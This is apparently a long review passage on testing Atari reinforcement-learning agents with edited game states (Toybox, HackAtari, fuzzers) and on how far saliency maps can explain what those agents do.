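The next test varied the ball's starting direction. Tosch and colleagues tried 72 directions, 5 degrees apart, and recorded how many points the agent scored with its one life. They expected a competent agent to return the ball from any direction and keep playing, although some of these angles may never have come up in training.

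Both agents scored nothing when the ball started out moving horizontally. Breakout has no gravity, so the ball bounces between the side walls forever and never reaches the paddle or the bricks. This counts as a failure under the rules of the test, even though no player could have passed.

When the ball was launched vertically, the agent with more training sometimes held the paddle still in the centre of the screen while the ball went straight up and down, hitting the exact middle of the paddle each time. The agent never lost the ball, but it made no progress. Tosch and colleagues remark that human players do not behave like this. The agent may have been stuck because the screen barely changed, which may also be why the Amidar agent stood still. A test that counted only lost balls would have scored this as perfect play, but this test also had a time limit, which made the lack of progress visible.

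The agents did better from other angles than the researchers had expected. The agent trained for 50 million steps cleared the whole wall at least once from every direction, presumably except the horizontal ones. Tosch and colleagues (2019) call this resilience "a powerful recommendation" for the training algorithms.

That reading is generous, because success in one trial out of 30 is a low bar and the scores varied widely. The unusual angle also probably lasts only until the ball first meets the paddle, since the rebound in Breakout depends on where the ball hits the paddle. The agent then has to make only one unfamiliar catch before playing as usual. Still, it did make those catches, which is good evidence that it tracks the ball and doesn't just replay a routine.

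### The nearly finished tunnel

In Breakout, a ball that gets behind the wall through a tunnel removes many bricks quickly. *From Pixels to Actions*, a 2015 Google Research post about DQN, describes an agent that first dug a tunnel at one end of the wall, and calls this strategy "surprisingly far-sighted". Later researchers repeated the idea, and some looked for support in saliency maps, which mark the parts of the screen that an agent's choice depends on.

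Ordinary games of Breakout can't show whether the agent is trying to make a tunnel, because an agent that always sends the ball to the same place will eventually break through there too. If a tester removes all but one brick of a tunnel somewhere else, an agent that seeks tunnels should aim for the remaining brick, while one that always aims at the same place should keep doing so.

Tosch and colleagues removed all but one brick from a column, left the rest of the wall intact, and timed how long the agent took to remove the remaining brick. They repeated this for every brick and mapped the results as before. The median times ranged from 17 to 400 steps. The agent trained for 10 million steps preferred the right side of the screen, and the one trained for 50 million preferred the central column. Both hit the ball to predictable places whatever the wall looked like, and the researchers rejected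 the claim that the agents seek tunnels.

The 2019 paper again reports the tunnel and launch-angle tests, but not the last-brick test, for a PPO agent trained for 50 million steps. This agent removed the bricks in one central column very quickly. It took somewhat longer with the column to the left and some bricks in the upper left, and about equally long with all the others, though the colour scale would hide quite large differences among slow bricks. The favoured column and the range of 17 to 400 steps match the 2018 agent's, so this may well be the same agent and shouldn't count as an independent result.

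The tunnel test is convincing evidence that these agents' aim does not follow the tunnel, but it does not show whether they lack interest in tunnels or the skill to hit a chosen brick. Skill may be the problem, since the last-brick test suggests that these agents can't aim well.

Ordinary play also could not produce most of the test boards. If the remaining brick is in the bottom row, the ball must have got past the wall to remove the five bricks above it, but every column is still blocked. The same is true of any remaining brick below the top row, so 90 of the 108 boards were unreachable in Witty and colleagues' sense. An agent might aim competently on boards like those it has met but lose this ability on unfamiliar ones. That would still be a serious limitation, but it would not mean that the agent had no strategy.

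The 2015 claim was about DQN, but Tosch and colleagues tested PPO, so the original agent may still have had a tunneling strategy. Their result does show that tunnels in ordinary games are not enough to establish that an agent has one.

### What the Breakout agents probably learned

Tosch and colleagues suggest some explanations for the uneven map of last bricks. The agent may have memorised a sequence of actions, or it may have learned only to keep the ball in play, without aiming. They do not choose between these, but memorisation is unlikely to be the main explanation, because no fixed sequence of actions could catch balls arriving from as many directions as they did in the other tests.

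An agent that has learned only to survive would fit the results of all three tests fairly well. It would catch the ball from nearly any angle, take a long time to hit an awkwardly placed brick, ignore a nearly finished tunnel, and sometimes get stuck in a safe loop. Its preference for one spot on the wall could come from usually hitting the ball with the same part of the paddle. A mean score of 777 is consistent with this, because a player who rarely misses will eventually clear most of the bricks.

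This is the simplest account that fits, but a different rule could produce the same failures. The agent might, for instance, aim at dense groups of bricks and have nothing to aim at when only one brick is left. To distinguish the two, a researcher would have to move a dense group around the board and see whether the ball follows. A failed acceptance test rules out the claimed behaviour, at least under the test's conditions, but doesn't identify the rule the agent follows.

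### Enemies in Amidar

Tosch and colleagues used Amidar to test whether an agent had learned to avoid enemies. Moving a standard enemy into the player's way has no lasting effect, because the enemy immediately jumps back to the route in its lookup table. They therefore compared the lookup table with Toybox's three other movement rules: random turns at junctions, pursuit of any player in sight, and "Amidar movement", in which an enemy travels diagonally and bounces off the edges of the board.

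The researchers took an agent trained with A2C against the lookup table and ran it under all four rules. They tested each rule with two starting arrangements, the usual one and one with the enemies close to the player, and ran each combination with and without the jump button, which lets the player pass through enemies.

From the usual start, the agent made easy progress at first under every rule because the enemies begin far away. Rewards became scarcer as the enemies closed in. When the enemies started nearby, the agent coped better than the researchers expected. They then found that it was using up its jumps at the very beginning.

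Without the jump button, the agent did about as well as before from the usual start. But with the enemies close by, the player died quickly under every rule except the lookup table. The game's design almost certainly explains that exception, since enemies that follow a table go straight back to their normal route, so the agent was in effect playing the ordinary game.

The scores from the crowded start alone would have suggested that the agent could evade enemies, but removing the jump button showed that it was jumping through them. It is unclear whether the agent jumped in response to the enemies. It may also use its jumps early in ordinary games, in which case the habit just happened to help here. Tosch and colleagues do not report when it normally jumps.

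They conclude that agents may have memorised the enemy paths they had seen rather than learned to avoid enemies. They are right to be cautious. An agent that relied on memorised paths would do badly once the enemies left them, but a player surrounded by pursuers and unable to jump might die quickly however well they understood the game. Neither people nor agents trained under the new rules played these versions for comparison. Witty and colleagues' test with one enemy shifted along its usual path is better evidence, because an agent trained with that change earned 74% of the ordinary reward, which shows that the altered game was playable.

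### Shields in Space Invaders

In Space Invaders, Tosch and colleagues removed two of the three shields to see whether the agent would spend more time under the remaining one, and tried this with each shield in turn. For comparison, they also ran the game for a fixed length of time with all three shields and with none.

The tests recorded the cannon's position at each step as well as the score. The agent's preferred positions did not appear to change in any version of the game, even when there were no shields.

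The result suggests that the agent had not learned to use shields for protection, though it may not have needed to. The researchers concede in a note on negative results that even random moves do fairly well in this version. If sheltering adds little to the score, training is unlikely to produce it, and a good player might ignore the shields too. The researchers add that their version already contained both random and adversarial enemy behaviour, so randomness in the enemies did not affect the agent's behaviour.

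Shields do seem to affect how agents play the original Space Invaders. In Farebrother, Machado and Bowling's tests of that game, DQN agents that had not trained with moving shields scored far less when the shields moved than agents that had. The Toybox result therefore probably reflects Toybox's version of the game more than agents in general.

### How much a few agents can show

Thirty trials describe one agent reasonably well, but they don't show how another agent trained with the same algorithm would behave. The Breakout conclusions rest on two agents, or three at most. These agents were trained for different lengths of time, so it is impossible to tell whether they favoured different spots because of the extra training or by chance.

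Clary and colleagues measured both kinds of variation on the ALE. They trained agents with A2C, ACKTR and PPO on five games, using ten seeds for each combination of algorithm and game, and had every agent play its game 100 times. They did not use sticky actions, which would have added randomness to the games.

For one set of ten Breakout agents, the mean score was 209.3 with a standard error of 3.2. This looks precise, but the scores covered nearly the whole range possible on the first wall. A standard error describes uncertainty about the mean, and it shrinks as the number of games grows. If it comes from all 1,000 games together, the standard deviation of a single game is roughly

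$$3.2\times\sqrt{1000}\approx 101$$

In Q\*bert, a game about hopping around a pyramid, the A2C agents had an average score of 2,425.4, with a standard error of 53.8. This average is misleading because each agent's scores fell into two groups, one low and one high, and the agents rarely scored near the average, which lay between them. ACKTR and PPO agents did not show this pattern, so the game is unlikely to be the cause.

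Space Invaders scores also fell into two groups, but these appeared only when Clary and colleagues combined the scores of all ten agents. Some seeds produced mostly weaker agents and others mostly stronger ones. Playing more games with one agent would reveal the two groups in Q\*bert but not in Space Invaders.

These results concern scores, whereas an acceptance test usually measures something narrower, such as where the ball goes. Two agents with identical scores could favour different columns, so it would be wrong to say that PPO agents in general favour the centre in Breakout. Tosch and colleagues' single example is enough to show that PPO with these settings can produce an agent that scores 777 and doesn't aim for tunnels. They describe their 2019 tests as a way to evaluate a single agent before use or to prove that a behaviour exists.

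If a team trains ten agents and picks the one with the best average score to test, part of that agent's lead will usually be luck, and its score will tend to fall when it plays again. Choosing the agent with the highest single score is worse, because it favours erratic agents over good ones. Clary and colleagues recommend scoring the chosen agent again on new games or applying a standard statistical correction. Playing more games with trained agents takes much less computation than training new ones.

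In Amidar, Tosch and colleagues ranked 30 agents, ten from each of three algorithms, under all four rules of enemy movement. But they did this only for the usual start with the jump button available, so the most striking Amidar result, the quick deaths without the button, comes from a single agent.

### Searching for failures

Tosch and colleagues devised each edit themselves, so they could find only the failures they had thought to look for. More recent software engineering research automates the search. A program generates many starting situations, runs the agent from each, and applies a test oracle, the rule that decides whether the outcome was acceptable. In *Gimitest*, Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) describe an open-source tool that does this by wrapping the functions that reset and advance an environment. They note that most environments offer no direct way to set the starting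 conditions, the same limitation that led to Toybox.

Automation makes the problem of the horizontal ball much more pressing, because a program that generates thousands of situations will generate many that nobody could survive. Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, found a way around this that doesn't require knowing the best possible play. They compare a situation $s$ with an easier version $t$, for example the same motorway with one car fewer. If the agent fails more often in the easier version, something must be wrong with the agent:

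$$P(\pi,t)>P(\pi,s)\ge P^*(s)\ge P^*(t)$$

Here $P(\pi,s)$ is the probability that an agent with policy $\pi$ fails from $s$, and $P^*(s)$ is the lowest probability that any policy could achieve. The tester observes the first inequality. The second holds because no agent can beat the best policy, and the third because $t$ is easier. Together they imply that the agent fails from $t$ more often than it has to.

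In a simple driving game where Eniser and colleagues could also compute the exact answer, the method found an average of 553 of the 589 faulty situations. In Lunar Lander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, they showed that at least half of the agent's failures were unavoidable, so just counting crashes would have made the agent look much worse than it was.

In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022) deal with impossible situations differently, by first finding a way to win. Their program searches for a route through a level of Super Mario Bros., backing up whenever Mario dies. The points on the successful route where it had to back up are dangerous because a wrong move there leads to certain death, but the route shows that survival is possible. The researchers then replay the route up to one of these points and let the agent play for 40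 steps. An agent with a large set of actions died in about 38% of these tests, and one that could only run and jump to the right died in 10%. Starting slightly before or after the dangerous points exposed further failures.

A testing method can find many failures but few kinds of failure. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared random testing with five fuzzers, programs that generate large numbers of varied test situations, often by altering earlier ones. They counted a failure only if a second, more reliable agent succeeded from the same start. In 12 hours of testing on a simulated two-legged robot, a fuzzer called MDPFuzz found 11,945 failures and random testing found 8,026. But in a driving simulator, MDPFuzz's failures fell into two groups of similar behaviour, compared with about six for random testing. The methods also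 tended to find failures from different starting situations, so using only one would miss failures that others find.

MDPFuzz relies partly on low rewards to tell it where to look, which works badly if the agent earns the same reward whenever it succeeds. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ignore rewards and start with the conditions that a person would expect to be hardest, such as a pole that is already tipping over. They spread the remaining tests as evenly as possible. They tried this on agents that fail in fewer than 0.3% of random tests and counted how many tests each method needed, on average, to find the first failure:

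| Task | Hardest first | Random | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 63 | 492 | 2,341 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 70 | 533 | 616 |
| Driving a weak car up a hill | 444 | 2,177 | 96 |
| Walking with a humanoid robot | 525 | 1,261 | 1,268 |

MDPFuzz did best on the hill task, where rewards are low all around the region in which the agent fails. On the pole task, where every success earns the same reward, it needed almost five times as many tests as random testing. On the humanoid task, it ran without one of its components because that component was too slow. These results seem to conflict with Kang and colleagues' ranking partly because the two teams measured different things, and a method can be slow to find its first failure but then find many more like it.

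On the three simpler tasks, Lin and colleagues also mapped where agents from several training algorithms failed. Many failures formed solid blocks around conditions that people would expect to be difficult. Others were isolated points that nobody would have predicted, and only evenly spread tests found them. Even a regular grid, like the 72 launch angles in Breakout, can miss an isolated failure between two angles.

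## Using Toybox to check what saliency maps are said to show

A saliency map is a heatmap laid over the game screen that marks the regions with the most influence on a network's output. People use these maps to explain an agent's play. For instance, if the gap in a Breakout wall lights up, they may infer that the agent is aiming for it. Atrey and colleagues used Toybox to test three such explanations and found little support for any of them. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses about an agent but can't confirm them.

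### Three ways to compute a map

The three tested methods all measure how much the network's output changes when part of the picture changes, but each alters the picture differently.

Jacobian saliency uses the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, computed it for a network's estimate $\hat V$ of the value of a state $s$:

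$$|\nabla_s \hat V(s)|$$

In the racing game Enduro, this map lit up the road, the score and especially the horizon, where new cars appear. A second map, for the advantage of the chosen action, lit up mainly when a car was directly ahead.

Gradient maps are often hard to read, partly because a tiny change to scattered pixels need not correspond to anything in the game. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, therefore blurred one small patch of the screen at a time. If $I$ is the original screen and $I'$ is the same screen with a blur around the point $(i,j)$, the saliency of that point is

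$$S(i,j)=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I)-\pi_u(I')\rVert^2$$

where $\pi_u$ is the list of numbers, one per action, that the network converts into probabilities. Blurring the ball makes its position less certain, so the ball gets a high score if the choice of action depends on where it is. A similar formula gives a map for the value estimate. This is perturbation saliency.

Object saliency removes whole objects. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, found each object by comparing the screen with stored pictures, painted it over with the background colour, and took the difference in the estimated value of the chosen action:

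$$w=Q(s,a)-Q(s_o,a)$$

where $s_o$ is the screen without the object. Unlike the other two, this measure has a sign. A positive $w$ means that the agent expects more reward with the object there, as with a pellet in Ms. Pac-Man, and a negative one that it expects less.

Perturbation maps have passed one fairly convincing test. Greydanus and colleagues trained networks to imitate an expert agent and added pixels at the top of the screen that revealed the expert's next move. Control networks received random pixels instead. The two kinds of network were indistinguishable in play, but the maps clearly showed which ones relied on the hints. When 31 students compared two such agents in Breakout, the share who picked the control agent as more robust rose from 35.5% without the maps to 58.1% with them.

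But that cue was very strong, and the researchers had planted it themselves. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) points out that this is the only case in which they verified the maps. For an ordinary agent, nobody knows what the network actually bases its actions on, so a map can't be checked against it.

### How researchers had used the maps

Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers that cited the main saliency methods. In 11 of them, they found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that used the maps as evidence. All 46 equated the bright regions with what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained its behaviour. Only three of the claims came with any further experimental evidence.

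Two of those three came from one paper, whose researchers altered the picture. They suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they put an extra pellet beside its usual route, and the agent did not eat it. The third concerned an agent playing Seaquest, a submarine game. It seemed not to have learned to surface when its oxygen ran low, and in further games it did usually die of suffocation.

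Many of the other claims would be hard to test. One was that a Seaquest agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy and shot at it, but it is unclear what observation could show that an agent had not misunderstood something. Others describe an agent that "celebrates in advance" of finishing a race or tracks its target before firing. Greydanus and colleagues had reported that their Breakout agent enters a "tunneling mode" within a single frame, on the grounds that the far left of the wall became salient and stayed so until the tunnel was finished.

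### Making a claim testable

To make such claims testable, Atrey and colleagues recommend writing them in a fixed form:

$$\{\text{concepts } X\}\text{ are salient} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{agent has learned } \{\text{representation } R\} \text{ resulting in } \{\text{behaviour } B\}$$

The concepts are things a person would name, such as bricks or enemies. An experimenter can then change the game while leaving the relevant concept intact. If the agent has learned the general representation $R$, the saliency should follow the concept to its new position.

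Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intervention by what they change:

- A distortion changes the pixels but not the game state. Blurring a patch of the screen is a distortion, so perturbation maps themselves consist of the results of many distortions.
- A semantics-preserving intervention changes the state but keeps the concept under study. Mirroring the Breakout wall moves the tunnel to the other side, but it is still a tunnel.
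- A fat-hand intervention changes the state and unintentionally changes the concept too. Teleporting the player to a new position is their example, because it also changes how far the player is from everything else.

Whether an edit preserves semantics depends on the claim being tested. Moving an enemy leaves it an enemy but changes whether it is nearby, so the edit would be right for testing a claim about distance but poor for testing one about enemies in general.

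Atrey and colleagues trained A2C agents for 40 million iterations on Toybox's Breakout and Amidar and computed all three kinds of map for the same edited states. They measured an object's saliency as the average over a box around it.

### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

According to the first hypothesis, salient bricks show that the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel and moves the paddle to hit the ball there. This hypothesis came from a frame in which the tunnel was strongly salient.

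Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways by various distances. The tunnel became less salient when they moved it left and more salient when they moved it right. The paddle was on the right, so perhaps the tunnel mattered more when it was close to the paddle. They therefore repeated the test with the ball and paddle moved to the far left. In a separate comparison, they mirrored the bricks alone, then the bricks, ball and paddle together. The original pattern did not reappear in any of these tests.

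The full mirror image is the cleanest of these tests because it preserves every distance in the scene and the right move is the old one mirrored. The paper concludes that the saliency depended heavily on location and was not a response to tunnels as such.

This experiment did not record where the agent sent the ball. Its results fit well with the behavioural test by Tosch and colleagues, in which PPO agents ignored nearly finished tunnels, but they don't rule out that the agent aims for tunnels only in the part of the wall where it usually makes them.

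### Changing the score in Amidar

In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Like the pattern of filled segments, the score corresponds to a particular point in the agent's usual game, so the agent could use it to tell where it was in that game. The second hypothesis was that the agent had learned to use the score to guide its movement around the board and so followed similar paths in every game.

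Atrey and colleagues manipulated the displayed score in four ways and ran 50 samples, recording the first 1,000 steps. All four manipulations reduced the reward, by different amounts, mostly because the agent died early. The saliency of the score hardly changed. They also calculated how closely the change in reward tracked the change in saliency from step to step:

| Displayed score | Correlation, object maps | Perturbation maps | Jacobian maps |
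|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.27 | −0.10 | not reported |
| Random number from 1 to 200, changed every 5 to 20 steps | 0.14 | −0.02 | 0.28 |
| Fixed at a number from 0 to 200 | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.29 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls by 1 to 20 per step | 0.12 | −0.09 | 0.26 |

Even the largest of these correlations accounts for only about 8% of the variation. The paper says that all but one of the correlations for object maps are statistically insignificant, but in its detailed results only the one for the fixed score is insignificant. This discrepancy matters little because the usual significance test assumes that successive steps of a game are independent, and they are far from independent.

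Similar maps with different rewards are a problem for the explanation because it infers the agent's behaviour from the map. Someone who saw only the maps would have given the same explanation for an agent following its route successfully and an agent about to walk into an enemy. If a map fits both behaviours equally well, it isn't evidence for either.

The formula for perturbation saliency shows how this can happen. Suppose that one displayed score, compared with a blurred one, adds a list of numbers $d$ to the network's outputs, and another score adds $-d$. The two scores push the agent towards opposite actions, but their saliency is identical:

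$$\tfrac12\lVert d\rVert^2=\tfrac12\lVert -d\rVert^2$$

The map shows that the output depends on the score, but not which actions the score favours. It also counts effects on actions the agent was never going to take. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that gives less weight to such effects. The paper gives only illustrative examples from Atari games, and its human and automated tests were all in chess.

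However, the experiment supports the maps more than Atrey and colleagues suggest. The score shouldn't matter to a player, but changing it made the agent play worse, so the agent probably did depend on it in some way, as the maps indicated. The maps could not show how the agent used the score. The agent may have used it to tell how far the game had progressed, or unfamiliar digits may simply have disrupted the network.

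### Moving enemies in Amidar

Enemies close to the player looked more salient than distant ones. The third hypothesis was that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and could therefore avoid them.

Atrey and colleagues first used 1,000 frames of unmodified play to check the impression that an enemy's saliency is related to its distance from the player. In the object maps, they found no consistent relationship across the five enemies. The researchers then moved salient enemies closer to the player or farther away at each step and again found almost no effect, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.04.

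In the perturbation maps from ordinary play, all five enemies were somewhat more salient when they were closer to the player, with correlations between distance and salience from −0.19 to −0.32. The impression therefore had some basis, although the paper summarises these results as a lack of correlation. When the researchers moved the enemies, the relationship largely disappeared, and only one enemy still showed a significant effect in the expected direction (−0.13). One possible reason is that the enemies follow fixed loops and tend to come near the player at particular times and places, so the network may be responding to those instead of to distance.

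There is less evidence about the other four enemies. They were salient less often, so the researchers had fewer frames to edit and could have missed a weak effect. The Jacobian results don't help, because the slope, correlation and p-value are all exactly zero for every enemy, which looks more like a failed measurement than a finding of no effect.

### How far the results reach

Atrey and colleagues used only A2C, with default settings. They describe their choice of model as arbitrary because they were testing a method of explanation, not a type of agent. That choice is reasonable for showing that maps can mislead. But they tested only three hypotheses, and picked them because the behaviour was unusual, interesting or popular, so their results can't show how often maps mislead.

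Averaging saliency over a box loses detail, because two quite different patterns inside the box around the score could have the same average. "Similar saliency" therefore means similar in total brightness. Boxes can also pick up saliency from neighbouring objects. For example, the player's figure is nearly always salient, so an enemy beside it may look more salient than it is. This error would tend to create the pattern in the third hypothesis, so it can't explain why the pattern mostly vanished.

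As in Tosch and colleagues' tunnel test, some of the edited frames may have been unfamiliar to the network. Ordinary play could produce a tunnel on the other side of the wall, but probably not a wall shifted by a few pixels, and no normal game of Amidar starts with 3,000 points. The explanation being tested was that the agent had learned to recognise tunnels in general, and a general ability should still work when the tunnel moves to the other side of the wall. Unfamiliarity is a fair objection to the claim that the agent had learned nothing about tunnels, which is not at issue here.

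### Without an editable game

Atrey and colleagues note that a researcher could, with more effort, reproduce all their Breakout edits by changing the pixels of ordinary screens. Researchers can test some hypotheses without edits. For example, if enemies are no more salient when they are close, that is strong evidence against the idea that closeness causes saliency.

Olson, Neal and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, reversed the process of editing the game and watching the agent. They chose a different action and had a generative network draw a similar screen on which the agent would take it. In Q\*bert, for example, one generated screen showed an adjacent square as already visited, and the agent would then jump the other way. The method works on the original games, but the generated screens sometimes break the games' rules, as in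 a Seaquest screen with two submarines.

### Attention trajectories and changed colours

Saliency maps remain popular, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes many variants. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Beylier, Selder and colleagues tried to make the maps more reliable by taking measurements over many frames and agents instead of inspecting single frames. They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms: A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN, a version of DQN that estimates the whole range of possible future rewards.

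They measured what they call attention, the share of saliency that falls on each type of object. In its simplest form, the attention to an object $o$ is

$$h(o)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\;\sum_{p\in P_o(x)} S_p(x)$$

where $X$ is a fixed set of 50 inputs, $P_o(x)$ is the set of pixels that belong to the object, and $S_p(x)$ is the normalised saliency of pixel $p$. Because the inputs stay the same throughout training, any change in $h$ must come from the network. For their main results they used layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the network and divides it among the pixels that contributed to it.

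Early in Breakout training, all four kinds of agent shifted their attention from the bricks and the score to the ball and the paddle. DQN and QR-DQN later shifted back to the bricks, which ended up with about 60% of their attention, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO.

Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks and measured the relative change in reward, $\Delta r=(r_{\text{changed}}-r_{\text{original}})/r_{\text{original}}$. It approached −1, a nearly complete loss of reward, for DQN and QR-DQN, but stayed near 0 for A2C and PPO. Changing a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the agents. Skill does not explain the difference between the agents, because QR-DQN scored about 400 on the ordinary game, roughly the same as A2C and PPO, while DQN scored about 200.

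The comparison of four algorithms is only weak evidence that attention predicts fragility, because the two groups they fall into differ in many other ways. In a more persuasive follow-up experiment, Beylier and colleagues varied how much past experience DQN and QR-DQN store to learn from, between 100 and a million steps. With the larger stores, attention to the bricks rose from about 25% to about 60%. DQN agents with smaller stores also coped better with the new colours, although the effect was weaker for QR-DQN and each setting had only three agents.

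Three other saliency methods also weighted the bricks heavily for DQN and QR-DQN, but the shares varied by method. One of them, SmoothGrad, gave the bricks much more weight in A2C and PPO agents than the others did. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* proposes settling such disagreements by testing explanation methods on a model of the Atari console itself, whose workings are fully known.

The 2025 study refines Atrey and colleagues' conclusion without overturning it. Saliency pooled over many frames and agents pointed to a real weakness that didn't show in the scores, so it is a better guide to where to look than the 2019 results alone suggest. But the colour change was needed to establish the weakness, and Beylier and colleagues write that attention profiles alone can't show whether a policy uses a feature. Their colour change is also a distortion in Atrey and colleagues' terms. It shows that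 the DQN agents depend on how the bricks look, but not whether the agents use the bricks to aim for a tunnel.

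## Pong with an opponent that stops moving

The HackAtari collection includes a version of Pong in which the opponent stands still after returning the ball, so its paddle no longer follows the ball while the ball approaches the agent. Delfosse and colleagues found that PPO agents trained on ordinary Pong fell from an average score of 16.0 to −12.6 in this version, although the ball was just as visible and the opponent should have been easier to beat. This result casts doubt on whether the agents understand the game, even though saliency maps of trained Pong agents highlight the ball and both paddles.

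### Finding the right bytes

To freeze the opponent, a researcher has to know where the game stores the opponent's position in the console's 128 bytes of working memory. HackAtari builds on two earlier projects that found such locations for many games. The older one is AtariARI, a set of locations that Ankesh Anand and colleagues published in 2019. According to *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023), Anand's team found them by studying disassembled game code.

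Researchers often can't tell where an object is on the screen from its memory location alone. Games add offsets when they draw objects, and Kangaroo stores the player's height partly as a category instead of a pixel position. AtariARI covers 22 games, and for six of them it lacks some of the information needed to play.

OCAtari converts the 128 bytes of a game's memory into a list of objects, each with a category, position, size and colour. To learn how each game uses its memory, OCAtari's makers had people, random agents and DQN agents play while a simple vision program tracked the objects by colour. They looked for correlations between the objects' positions and each byte, and changed bytes one at a time to see what happened on the screen. OCAtari covers more than 40 games, and reading the objects from memory is about 50 times faster than finding them in the picture.

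In Pong, cells 21 and 50 both match the height of the opponent's paddle on the screen, so correlation alone cannot show which one controls it. Changing each cell in turn shows that cell 21 controls the paddle and cell 50 is a copy.

### Freezing the opponent

HackAtari calls this version "lazy enemy". At every step, the program compares the ball's horizontal position $x$ with its position one step earlier. The agent plays on the right, so a rising $x$ means that the ball is coming towards it. The program then sets the opponent's height $y^{\text{opp}}$ as follows:

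$$y^{\text{opp}}_t=\begin{cases} y^{\text{opp}}_{t-1} & \text{if } x_t > x_{t-1}\\ \text{the game's own value} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

While the ball approaches the agent, the program keeps writing the old height of the opponent's paddle back into memory, so the paddle stays where it was when it hit the ball. Once the agent returns the ball, the opponent moves normally. In a later description, Blüml and colleagues read the ball's direction from the memory cell that holds its horizontal speed, which has the same effect.

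The edit doesn't change the ball, so the agent still has to move its paddle to wherever the ball will arrive. The opponent is at a disadvantage because it normally follows the ball all the way to the agent and back, and now it has only half that time to move. It may therefore arrive late and hit the ball with the edge of its paddle more often. Edge shots leave at steeper angles, so the agent may face somewhat harder returns.

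### Step, reset and reward changes

Freezing the opponent or disabling an object requires an edit at every step, because the game would otherwise undo the change. Other changes, such as a new level layout or a random starting position, need to be made only when the game resets.

HackAtari also lets researchers replace the reward. In Skiing, the game reports a combined score for time and missed gates only at the end of a run, which makes the game hard to learn. But memory cell 107 counts down from 32 as the skier passes the gates, so a few lines of code can reward the agent at each gate. A new reward makes no difference to an agent that has finished training, so these changes are useful for training but not for zero-shot tests.

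Researchers can combine several changes in one game. In Pong, they can also make the ball drift in any of four directions, at five strengths. This test is less informative because the drift would make the game harder for any player.

The first release of HackAtari, in 2024, had 50 variations of 16 games. By May 2025, Blüml and colleagues counted more than 224 variations of more than 33 games. HackAtari also includes Atari's own modes and difficulties. The memory edits add almost no running time, so training on a variation takes about as long as training on the original.

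### Why the opponent's paddle is a useful cue

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the computer's paddle and the ball, recorded every ten frames while a random agent played for 100,000 frames. The correlation is probably lower against a good agent, which wins points by sending the ball where the opponent can't reach it. But the agent mainly needs the opponent's position as a cue while the ball is coming towards it, when the opponent has only just hit the ball.

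A simplified model shows why training does little to discourage this shortcut. Suppose the agent estimates the ball's height from a mixture of the ball and the opponent's paddle:

$$\hat y = w\,y^{\text{ball}} + (1-w)\,y^{\text{opp}}$$

In ordinary Pong the two heights are nearly equal, so every value of $w$ between 0 and 1 gives almost the same estimate and almost the same score. The agent has no strong reason to learn $w=1$, which would mean watching only the ball. When the opponent freezes, the error becomes

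$$\hat y - y^{\text{ball}} = (1-w)\,(y^{\text{opp}}-y^{\text{ball}})$$

This error is small if the ball travels horizontally and large if it climbs or drops on its way across, because the opponent's paddle stays at the height where it hit the ball. An agent that relied entirely on that paddle would therefore still return some shots.

The paddle may even be the better cue for an agent that plays from pixels, because the console makes the ball flicker.

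### Scores against the frozen opponent

Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO on 10 million frames with three seeds. They tested the agents over 30 games and had a few people play both versions:

| Player | Ordinary Pong | Frozen opponent |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, trained on ordinary Pong | 16.0 ± 3.4 | −12.6 ± 2.4 |
| PPO, trained with the frozen opponent | not reported | 18.1 ± 4.4 |
| People | −13.7 ± 2.3 | −12.2 ± 6.4 |
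| Random play | not reported | −20.1 ± 0.4 |

A score of 16 corresponds to winning by 21 points to 5, and −12.6 to losing by about 21 to 8. The agents trained with the frozen opponent scored 18.1, so PPO can learn to play this version well. Their success is the best evidence that the ordinary agents failed because of what they had learned rather than because the game had become too hard. The ordinary agents still did considerably better than random play, which is consistent with their catching the flatter shots.

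The human scores are much less informative. People lost heavily in both versions, and after its collapse the PPO agent played about as well as they did. Their scores also started too close to the minimum of −21 to drop by anything like the 28.6 points that PPO lost. In the larger study by Blüml and colleagues, people again averaged −15.2 on ordinary Pong and −12.2 with the frozen opponent. The slight rise is consistent with an easier game, but the uncertainty ranges overlap widely, and everyone played the altered version last, after more practice. Testing people who are good at Pong would be more informative. The professional game testers whose scores are the usual human reference averaged 14.6 on the ordinary game.

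Blüml and colleagues also tested six algorithms, with agents trained on 200 million frames. The scores are interquartile means, which average only the middle half of the results to reduce the influence of a few extreme games. C51, i-DQN and M-DQN are variants of DQN.

| Algorithm | Ordinary Pong | Frozen opponent |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
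| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

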